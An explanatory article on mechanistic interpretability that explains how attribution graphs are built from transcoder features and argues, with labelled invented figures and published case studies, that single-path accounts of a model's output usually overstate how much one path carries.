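# Telling the story of one path when a model's output depends on many

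## What is an attribution graph, and what does a one-path account say about it?

An attribution graph is a map of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. It splits the output into contributions from the words of the prompt and from the model's intermediate steps, with arrows showing how much each contribution adds to the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in understandable terms, use these graphs to study how models recall facts, add numbers and choose rhymes. A full graph can contain millions of arrows, but readers often get a one-sentence description of a single chain of steps, such as "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin". A description like this, which leaves out the other contributions, is a one-path account. How much researchers can claim from it depends on what the arrows represent, which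 depends on how they built the graph.

### The model and its replacement

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next one. Its layers run one after another, and each adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, at every token position. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a set of artificial neurons, processes the information at each position separately. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

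Neurons make poor units for an explanation because a single neuron is often active for several unrelated reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to models representing more concepts than they have neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activity in different units, called features. A feature is active on few inputs, and people can often label it (for example, "Texas") by reading the texts on which it is most active.

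The network that supplies the features is a transcoder. It receives the same input *h* as an MLP layer and learns to imitate that layer's output in two steps:

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), then output ≈ *W*<sub>dec</sub> *z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

The list *z* holds the activity of every feature, and training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero. The list is also very long, which reduces the need to pack several concepts into one unit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), for example, used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the imitated MLP output of that layer and all later ones. This design is meant to reduce duplicate features. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept tends to reappear as a new feature at several layers,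 and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLT-Forge* that these duplicates make the graph larger.

Replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoder features produces an imperfect copy called a replacement model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They tested their best replacement for an 18-layer research model on varied prompts that the original had completed correctly but without high confidence, and the two models agreed on the most likely next token half the time.

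To study a particular prompt, researchers measure the difference between what each MLP layer produced and what the transcoder features reconstructed, then add it back as a fixed error term. They also hold constant the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others, and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activity. The result is the local replacement model, whose activity and logits match the original model's exactly on that prompt. This match does not guarantee that the two models compute the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

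### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model at work. It has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt. They have outgoing edges only.
- Feature nodes stand for one feature active at one token position, so a feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes. They have incoming and outgoing edges.
- Error nodes hold what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They feed other nodes, but they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them.
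- Output nodes stand for the logits of candidate next tokens. They have incoming edges only.

Features with zero activity do not appear, even where their silence matters to the answer.

An edge is the direct contribution of a source node *s* to a target node *t*. For a source feature, it is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

*A*<sub>s→t</sub> = *a*<sub>s</sub> × *w*<sub>s→t</sub>

The weight measures how far one unit of activity in the source raises or lowers the target's input. It covers every route between the two that runs only through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. An effect that travels by way of a third feature belongs to a path of two or more edges instead. Because the local replacement model holds constant everything between features that could bend these contributions, they simply add up. A feature's input before its threshold is the sum of its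 incoming edges:

*h*<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> *A*<sub>s→t</sub>

If the sum clears the threshold, the feature is active; if not, the feature stays at zero.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, which makes an edge of 6. A "state" feature adds 2, an error node adds 3, and another feature subtracts 1, so the "Texas" feature receives a total input of 10. That total is exact, but 3 of it comes from the error node, which no one can explain. Someone who mentions only Dallas leaves out three of the four inputs.

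*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an earlier version of this accounting that starts from paths. Its algorithm takes a set of important paths, extends each by one step in every possible way, keeps only the strongest, and merges them into a graph. A node's attribution is its total over all the distinct paths that begin there. If every path were included and the transcoder were perfect, that total would equal the sum of the node's incoming edges. Neither condition holds in practice, but error nodes can make up the difference.

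A path is a sequence of edges from a source node to an output. Its strength is the product of its normalised edge weights. The influence of one node on another is the sum of the strengths of all paths between them. The path share is the strength of one path divided by the total influence on the output, or by the total influence from a named source.

Because these graphs hold attention patterns fixed, their edges show what information attention carried from one position to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate how much this can leave out with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features active on tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that computation ran through attention.

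### From graph to sentence

The best-known example of turning a graph into a story comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The researchers computed a graph backwards from that output, then pruned it by removing the nodes and edges with the least influence so that a person could read the rest. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes. They then labelled features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped related features into supernodes, each of which a reader treats as a single step. One supernode held features for Texas, and another, "say Austin", held features that make the token "Austin" more likely.

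In the resulting diagram, Dallas features promote Texas features, which promote "say Austin". A second branch starts at the word "capital" and runs through a "say a capital" supernode, which also leads to "say Austin". The researchers' shorthand includes both branches, with Dallas leading to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together leading to Austin. An account without the second branch, "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin", is easy to remember but doesn't explain why the model named the capital of Texas rather than its largest city.

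Later retellings mostly describe only the chain. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post for the general public, describes the model first activating features for Dallas being in Texas and then connecting these to the separate fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. The post warns near its start that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, but the passage on Dallas does not repeat this. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* also describes the model activating "Texas" first and using it to arrive at "Austin".

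Specialists compress the finding in much the same way. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose system *ADAG* labels attribution graphs automatically, summarise analyses of three different models as two steps, recalling the state and then its capital. Yet they list eight supernodes when they score descriptions for this task, and the one-path account includes only three of them. The eight are Dallas, Texas, capital, state, location, "say Austin", "say a capital" and "say a location".

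None of this makes the chain false. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same order of steps in Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model, alongside "shortcut" paths that run straight from Dallas to Austin. But a reader can take the sentence to mean several things, which need very different evidence.

### Four claims in one sentence

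| Level | What "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | There is a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. | The edges of the graph, with an intervention to confirm that the original model has the path too |
| 2. Share | The path contributes a stated share of the influence on "Austin". | The path's strength and the total it is divided by |
| 3. Sufficiency | The path would produce "Austin" without the rest. | A test that keeps the path and disables the other contributions |
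| 4. Mechanism | This is how the model gets to "Austin", and little else matters. | A test that removes the path, plus evidence that no other route does comparable work |

The first level of claim, that a path exists, is easy to meet because a graph with thousands of edges contains a great many paths. A path's presence doesn't show how large its contribution is. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues claim roughly this much for their own case studies. They call them "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in some context, and they describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

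A claim about a path's share of the influence needs a number, and Hanna and Ameisen measured a comparable one for a group of features rather than a single path. They gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if the word after it is "accountant". They measured how much of the influence flowing from the prompt to the output passed through features for the planned word. The proportion was not large, even when the model correctly chose "an". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that much of the rest passes through features that promote either article, "a" or "an". The planning route can therefore be real (level 1) and still carry a modest share of the influence (level 2).

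The next two levels depend on ablation, which means switching off part of a model, or replacing its activity, to see what changes. Researchers usually apply it to circuits, the parts of a model's computation they single out as responsible for a behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the output without the rest of the model, and necessary if the output fails without it. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes the standard pair of tests, which run the circuit alone and then everything except the circuit, checking each time whether the behaviour remains.

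*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) explains that how well a circuit performs on its own does not show how much the intact model depends on it, since other components may compensate when it is removed. If two separate routes could each produce the answer "Austin" alone, both would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. It would be wrong to call either one "the mechanism", even though each had passed a demanding test. Necessity can also be too strict a standard for importance, so a path that falls short of level 4 may still account for much of the output. Ameisen and colleagues often found several mechanisms working in parallel, and they argue that such mechanisms can be worth identifying even when removing any one of them would leave the output unchanged.

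The fourth level also shifts the claim from the replacement model to the original model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of research on a closely related way of finding features, treats a mechanistic claim as one about the computation of the unmodified model. An attribution graph describes the local replacement model on one prompt, so by itself it is only a hypothesis about what the original model does on that prompt. The joint review calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

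In these terms, an account overstates its case when it presents evidence for an earlier claim as evidence for a later one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) defend a similar rule in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions about correlation, about interventions and about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. They argue that if changing some internal activity changes how often a model refuses requests, a researcher may report that effect under the tested conditions but may not claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. The rule also applies to the four levels here, although they do not match Pearl's three rungs, since tests of sufficiency and necessity are both interventions.

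There is some evidence that researchers make this mistake. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers for a related fault: using a validation result, such as the effect of an ablation, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed for it to do so. One of those assumptions is that the pathway being tested is the only one operating. Five of the papers did this outright, three did it in part, and two avoided it. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single coder rated them, so the count cannot show how common the fault is. The audit also did not look specifically at one-path accounts.

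A one-path account of an attribution graph may overstate the path's importance for two reasons. Pruning removes the weaker nodes and edges before anyone reads the graph, which may make a path look more dominant than it was in the full graph. Readers may also prefer a simple chain and pick one out of a graph that still shows several. If pruning is to blame, researchers could publish a measure of what they removed, but this would not correct a preference for simple chains, which would distort the account of even a complete graph.

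## How much of an output can one path carry?

To calculate a path's share of an output, researchers need to divide by a total that includes every path through the graph. There are usually too many paths to list, but a short matrix calculation can add them up. The total puts a limit on how much of the output a single path can account for, even in an unpruned graph.

### Adding up every path

The edge weights in an attribution graph can be positive or negative and of any size. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights into the same target, so that the weights into each node sum to 1. A normalised weight of 0.40 means that a source supplies 40% of the target's total absolute input, whether it pushes the target up or down.

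Call the resulting matrix *A*. Its entry *A*<sub>ts</sub> is the normalised weight of the edge from source *s* to target *t*, or zero if there is no such edge. Since the strength of a path is the product of its normalised edge weights, multiplying *A* by itself adds up all the paths of two edges:

(*A*²)<sub>ts</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *A*<sub>tk</sub> × *A*<sub>ks</sub>

Each term in the sum goes through one intermediate node *k*. In the same way, *A*³ adds up the paths of three edges, and so on. The influence matrix *B* contains the total for paths of every length:

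*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The series looks endless, but it stops. Edges only run forwards through the model, so a path can never return to a node it has left. In a graph with *N* nodes, no path has more than *N* − 1 edges, and *A*<sup>N</sup> contains only zeros. Now let *S* = *I* + *A* + *A*² + … + *A*<sup>N−1</sup>, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying *S* by *I* − *A* cancels every term except the first and the last:

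(*I* − *A*)*S* = *I* − *A*<sup>N</sup> = *I*

*S* is therefore the inverse of *I* − *A*. Subtracting the *I* at the start of the series leaves the influence matrix:

*B* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

The same identity appears in work on other kinds of graph. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for graphs that connect image patches and words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the equivalent form *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹ to trace an answer back to the prompt through the intermediate text the model generated.

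Normalisation limits the strength of a single path in two ways. First, no edge weight exceeds 1, so an extra step can never make a path stronger, and a path is never stronger than its weakest edge. To carry half of the output, a path of three equally strong edges would need a weight of about 0.79 on each edge, and a path of seven would need about 0.91. Second, the weights of the edges into a node sum to 1, so the more a node receives from elsewhere, the less is left for the path in question. If every node had ten equal inputs, there would be 1,000 three-edge paths into the output, each with a strength of 0.001.

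### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They describe a small graph for the Dallas prompt, after normalisation.

| Target | Inputs |
|---|---|
| "Austin" output | 0.40 from "say Austin", 0.15 from Texas, 0.10 from Dallas, 0.02 from each of ten weak features, 0.15 from error |
| "Say Austin" | 0.50 from Texas, 0.25 from "say a capital", 0.10 from Dallas, 0.15 from error |
| Texas | 0.60 from Dallas, 0.20 from other tokens, 0.20 from error |

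To keep the example small, the tracing stops at "say a capital" and at the ten weak features. In a real graph, these would have their own inputs, some of which might come from Dallas.

Dallas reaches the output by four paths:

| Path from Dallas | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Through "say Austin" | 0.10 × 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Through Texas | 0.60 × 0.15 | 0.09 |
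| Through Texas, then "say Austin" | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 | 0.12 |
| All four | | 0.35 |

The powers of *A* give the same answer by length: 0.10 for one edge, 0.13 for two and 0.12 for three.

"Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" describes the last of the four paths, which carries 12% of the total influence on the output and about a third of the influence that comes from Dallas (0.12 out of 0.35). A writer could truthfully report either number, but they are shares of different totals. The remaining 0.23 of Dallas's influence takes other paths, including 0.14 that never passes through Texas.

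The ten weak features together carry 0.20, more than the chain, although a reader would probably not mention any of them. Errors carry 0.28: 0.15 directly, 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 through "say Austin", and 0.07 through Texas. The rest comes from "say a capital" (0.10) and from other tokens by way of Texas (0.07), which brings the sum to 1.00. The chain is the strongest path that starts at a word in the prompt, but the direct edge from the error term (0.15) is stronger.

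Errors also limit how much of the output any chain could carry. In this example, they make up 0.20 of the input to Texas and 0.15 of the input at each of the next two steps. Even if all the remaining input ran along a single chain, that chain would carry only 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.58 of the output.

Weak features may matter as a group even if removing any one of them would hardly change the output. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) switched off the features of cross-layer transcoders one at a time and found that most had no effect, which it attributes to redundancy. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B, another small open model. If features can stand in for one another, removing them one at a time reveals little about what they contribute together.

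### How the share changes with the unit

A path is only one of the things that a researcher might measure. The same invented graph gives quite different shares for edges, nodes and families of paths:

| What the researcher counts | Share of the "Austin" output |
|---|---|
| The path from Dallas through Texas and "say Austin" | 0.12 |
| Every path that uses the edge from Texas to "say Austin" | 0.20 |
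| Every path from Dallas that goes through Texas | 0.21 |
| Every path through Texas, from any source | 0.35 |
| Every path through "say Austin", from any source | 0.40 |

All of these are correct, but it is a mistake to measure a node's influence and use the result to describe a path. Texas's influence of 0.35 includes influence from errors and other tokens, as well as the edge that skips "say Austin". Node influences also overlap, so they can't be added together. Half of the 0.40 that passes through "say Austin" has already passed through Texas.

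A node can have a lot of influence without lying on any strong path. In a second invented case, five tokens each supply 0.20 of the input to a feature. The feature supplies half of the input to each of ten later features, and each of those supplies 0.08 of the output. The feature's influence is 10 × 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.40. But it lies on 50 paths, each with a strength of only 0.008. Someone looking for the strongest path could miss this feature.

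Grouping has the opposite effect. If "Texas" in the first example were a supernode of six equally strong features, the chain would consist of six paths of 0.02 each. The grouped chain is much stronger than ungrouped weak features, but part of the difference comes from the grouping. Supernodes also vary in size. In one graph for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues had a supernode with six features and another with one.

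Even a single edge combines many paths, because its weight is the sum of many routes through the residual stream and attention. No smallest unit defines "one path", so a path's share of the output is meaningful only when the unit is specified.

### What unsigned weights hide

Taking absolute values makes the arithmetic well behaved, but it removes the difference between promoting an output and suppressing it. Suppose that a node receives inputs of +5, +4 and −8, so the net effect is 1. The largest positive input is five times the net effect. There are at least three ways to express its share:

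| Input | Divided by the net effect | Share using absolute values | Share with negative inputs set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 5.00 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| +4 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| −8 | −8.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

With absolute values, the input that suppresses the node gets the largest share, so a path through it could look like the main route to an output that it makes less likely. The +5 input gets a share of only 0.29, although removing it would lower the net effect from 1 to −4. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative inputs to zero as an alternative. This nearly doubles the +5 input's share and omits the suppression.

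Ameisen and colleagues found suppression in a real graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where basketball features had positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Signs also combine along a path, so a feature that suppresses a suppressor promotes the output. The path's unsigned strength would be the same if both edges were positive.

Keeping the signs also causes problems. Walker and Ewetz argue that passing negative values through a graph produces unstable magnitudes, signs that flip back and forth, and information that cancels out. In the table, for example, dividing by the net effect gives weights of 5, 4 and −8. Two such steps in a row could give a path a strength of 25 or 64, so path strengths would no longer behave like shares. Unsigned weights avoid this, but they measure a path's share of all the effects on an output, whether positive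 or negative, and not how far the path raised the output.

### Path length and the type of transcoder

The type of transcoder also affects each path's share of the output, because it changes the number of edges in a path. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the same prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The average path from a token to the output had 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

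Much of the difference comes from amplification, where similar features activate one another in sequence. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer.

Shorter paths tend to have larger shares. If each edge carried half of its target's input, a path of two edges would have a strength of 0.25, and a path of four edges about 0.06. Merging duplicate features also combines paths that the per-layer graph would count separately. A path can therefore look more dominant under a cross-layer transcoder even though the original model has not changed, so path shares are not comparable across the two types of graph.

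The longer graph is not necessarily better. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a long amplification chain breaks if the transcoder lacks a feature for just one step, and researchers then cannot trace the path any further back. But the shorter graph can leave out real structure. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. If the original model works this way, the shorter path is easier to read partly because it represents the model less faithfully.

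### Earlier path decompositions

Researchers were breaking neural networks into paths well before attribution graphs existed. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie studied image classifiers in which each block adds its result to a running total, as the layers of a language model do. Data can go through a block or bypass it, so a network with *n* blocks has 2<sup>n</sup> paths. Deleting one block removes half of these paths, but in a network with 54 blocks, most single deletions did not noticeably affect performance.

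Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient, the signal that adjusts a network during training, came through paths of different lengths. The gradient through a path fell roughly exponentially with each additional block. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which made up only 0.45% of all paths. But 0.45% of 2<sup>54</sup> is still about 80 trillion paths, far too many to describe.

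Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, later wrote out the terms of this expansion. They note that the paths share parameters, so the network is not simply combining the results of independent models. The blocks are also non-linear, so terms involving several blocks depend on the blocks' derivatives and are not plain chains of one block after another. Attribution graphs avoid this complication by holding the non-linear parts between features constant.

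Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of how much of an effect single paths carry in a language model, in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and uses gates to control what it remembers. Lu and colleagues asked how a subject being singular or plural ("boy" or "boys") affects the model's choice between "runs" and "run". They used the chain rule from calculus to split the effect into a sum over paths, separated the positive contributions from the negative ones, and calculated the strongest path's share of the positive total.

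| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Strongest path's share, singular subject | Strongest path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| A prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| A longer phrase | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

The strongest path followed the same pattern through the network in every case, but its share of the effect fell as the number of paths grew. Even 3% is far more than an equal split among 41,561 paths would give, though it is still a small part of the whole effect.

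Lu and colleagues then tested whether the network relied on this path. When they held the gates on the path at their average values, accuracy fell from 87% to 51% for sentences with a prepositional phrase and from 96% to 55% for those with a longer one, where guessing would score 50%. When they kept only the gates on the path and held the others at their averages, accuracy was about 70% on both sets. They concluded that the path accounts for most of the network's handling of number. However, fixing a gate disables every path that runs through it, so the result shows that a family of paths is important, and any one of them may carry only a small share.

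### Is the sum of all paths the right total?

A path share also depends on the assumption that adding up all paths gives a sensible measure of influence. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) found a case where it does not, in graphs made of attention weights, where the nodes are tokens at each layer. A common method called attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and sums over all paths, much like the influence matrix. But earlier tokens have many more routes to the answer. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer position, but about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> from a token 100 positions back. The sum therefore mostly reflected how early a token came.

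Jin and colleagues compared several scores with the measured effect of replacing tokens, using 576 prompts and four models. A score based on the single best route had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Its correlation was 0.23 to 0.50 higher than rollout's in each of nine datasets. This score penalises weak links more heavily than path strength does, but a version that multiplied the weights had a correlation at most 0.10 lower, so it also did better than rollout.

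Yuan and colleagues report the opposite for models that reason about images in words. In one example, the answer depended on an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through several words of the model's reasoning, including "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all the paths. They chose this single example to illustrate their method, but across six benchmarks the method also identified the important image patches and words less accurately when they left out the indirect paths.

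The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In most of their prompts, Jin and colleagues asked the model to look up or copy something, and the best route from the answer token was a single jump in at least 94% of cases. But the single-route score also did better on their 34 two-step lookups, so how the graph is built probably matters too. Attention gives at least a little weight to every earlier token, which creates a vast number of weak routes. Before building their graph, Yuan and colleagues subtract the contribution that tokens of the same kind share, which may remove many of these weak routes.

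Attribution graphs have fewer weak routes of this sort because only around a hundred features are active at each token position. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found that influence, which sums over all paths, predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges or activation levels did. Between pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72. These results give some support for using the sum of all paths as the total when calculating one path's share. The comparison did not include the strongest single path, so that path might have predicted the effects just as well.

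## Which behaviours have been found to run on several paths at once?

Researchers have found parallel paths when models add or compare numbers, recall facts about people, and answer two-step questions such as the one about Dallas. Some parallel paths are duplicates, so either could produce the answer alone. Others are complementary, so the model needs all of them because each supplies part of the answer, such as the last digit of a sum. An account that describes only one path makes it look more necessary than it is if the others are duplicates, and leaves part of the answer unexplained if they are complementary.

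### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The Dallas prompt involves both kinds. The path through Texas and the path from "capital" are complementary, because one points to Texas and the other to capital cities. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also found that the two-step path coexists with "shortcut" reasoning, in which Dallas contributes to "Austin" without Texas in between. A model could learn such a shortcut by memorising similar sentences in its training data.

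The researchers then tested the paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by inhibiting one supernode at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affected Texas. Inhibiting "say a capital" directly led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

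They also replaced the intermediate step. They took a set of California features from a second prompt, which had Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

These results are good evidence that the two-step path exists in Claude and can determine the answer, but they don't show how strong the shortcuts are. The swap did not change the Dallas features, so any shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" was presumably still working, and the California features outweighed it. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, so the swap does not compare the two routes at their normal strength.

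The joint review found both routes in Gemma-2 (2B), a much weaker model, so the mixture is not unique to Claude. The review does not give the share of either route.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often models take the intermediate step. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, 50 questions like the one about Dallas, and varied the activity of a single neuron associated with statements about state capitals from zero to twice its normal level. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The state's name was therefore available inside the model for those questions, but the original answer may not have depended on it.

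Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give firmer numbers for a different kind of two-step question, such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that Llama-3.1-8B first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. To show this, they took the part of the model's activity that carries the result in a month question and copied it into an unrelated addition prompt. The model then output the month question's sum, or a number exactly 100 too high, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month.

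The copied activity often contained the correct sum even when the model had answered the month question wrongly. For questions such as twenty months after October, the sum (30) appeared in 63% of these tests, so the model had often completed the first step but failed at the second. Copying activity in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, made the model name the matching month about as often as it answers such questions correctly. This shows that the sum is present and that later layers can use it.

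### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found three main paths from the two numbers to "95". In the path that handles the final digits, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. The other two handle the size of the numbers, one roughly and one more precisely, and together indicate a sum of around 92. Late in the model, these results combine in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the output.

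One path gives the final digit, 5, and another gives the approximate size, about 92. Neither is enough alone, since 85 also ends in 5 and 94 is also close to 92. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the final-digit path and the size path were separate by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing a final-digit feature weakened the rest of that path but left the size path mostly intact, while suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path without changing the final digits.

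The effects on the answer fit the story less well. With the "_6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. This makes sense if the size paths preserve the 9 in the tens place and the model adds the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numerology. Both answers kept the 9 in the tens place, which is consistent with separate paths for size and final digit. But the 91 doesn't fit the more detailed account of how the final digit changes, and an article that mentioned only the 98 would make that account look stronger than it is.

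Evidence that a behaviour can run on several paths at once predates attribution graphs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described arithmetic in Llama3-8B and three other models as a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it. On 226 − 68, for example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the logits of 158 and other numbers in that range. The correct answer ends up with the highest logit because many such neurons raise it at once.

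Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation into types of heuristic. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other types still raised the logit of the correct answer, and partly because some heuristics failed to respond to prompts that fitted their pattern. Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Claude and also mapped the connections between them, showing that simple heuristics about the inputs feed more specific ones about the sum.

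### Facts that add up

In the same work, Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Another runs from the name to features related to basketball. Ablating the features for either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a smaller effect on the other group of features, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

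Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, had already found this division in Pythia-2.8b, an open model. They did not use transcoders. They measured how much the MLP layers and individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, contribute directly to the logits. For a prompt about the sport that someone plays, the contributions fall into four types:

| Component | Part of the prompt it draws on | What it promotes |
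|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The person's name | Facts about the person, whatever the question |
| Relation heads | "plays the sport of" | Many sports, whoever the person is |
| Mixed heads | Both | The correct sport, along with others |
| MLP layers | Probably the relation | Many sports |

Using a small, handwritten set of facts, Chughtai and colleagues found that most of the components involved could not reliably pick out the right answer alone, but the right answer came out ahead when the model added their outputs together. One subject head, for example, promoted "basketball" even when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from. The team suggests, but did not test, that models may find several shallow computations easier to learn than one deep one.

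They illustrate the idea with a model that has to recognise multiples of 6. It could add 1 point if a number is even and 1 point if it is divisible by 3, then subtract 1.5 from the total. The number 12 would score 0.5, while 8 and 9 would each score −0.5. The explanation "12 is even, so it is a multiple of 6" would describe a real contribution to the score but give the wrong rule.

Completing an acronym also depends on several paths. When Ameisen and colleagues asked their research model to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it produced "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, so an account of one path would explain only one letter.

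### "Greater than" in GPT-2

The heuristics in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, are harder to classify. The joint review describes a study by the interpretability company Goodfire of the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Other features promoted large numbers regardless of the first year, which is better than guessing but often wrong. Another feature responded to odd numbers by promoting even ones, which has no obvious use for this task.

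These features overlap but are not exact duplicates, and at least one seems irrelevant to the task. Someone describing a single path would probably choose the first feature because it makes the most sense. But the joint review suggests that this feature's narrow focus comes from the transcoder, whose training rewards features that are rarely active. Earlier research using other methods gave a somewhat different account of how GPT-2 does the same task.

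### How much of the spread comes from the transcoder?

A transcoder may divide a concept that the model represents as one unit into ten features, which is known as feature splitting. The graph will then show ten paths where the model has one. Ameisen and colleagues looked for feature splitting by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A general "say during" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features tended to become more specific as the transcoder got larger.

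The "during" test compares different prompts and shows that a chain of features traced on one prompt may not recur on another, even when the output is the same. Splitting spreads the effect within a single prompt only if several of the narrow features are active together. This happened in the acronym graph, which had three features for the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. All three promoted the same later nodes, and only the initial D mattered for the answer, so a reader could reasonably count their three paths as one.

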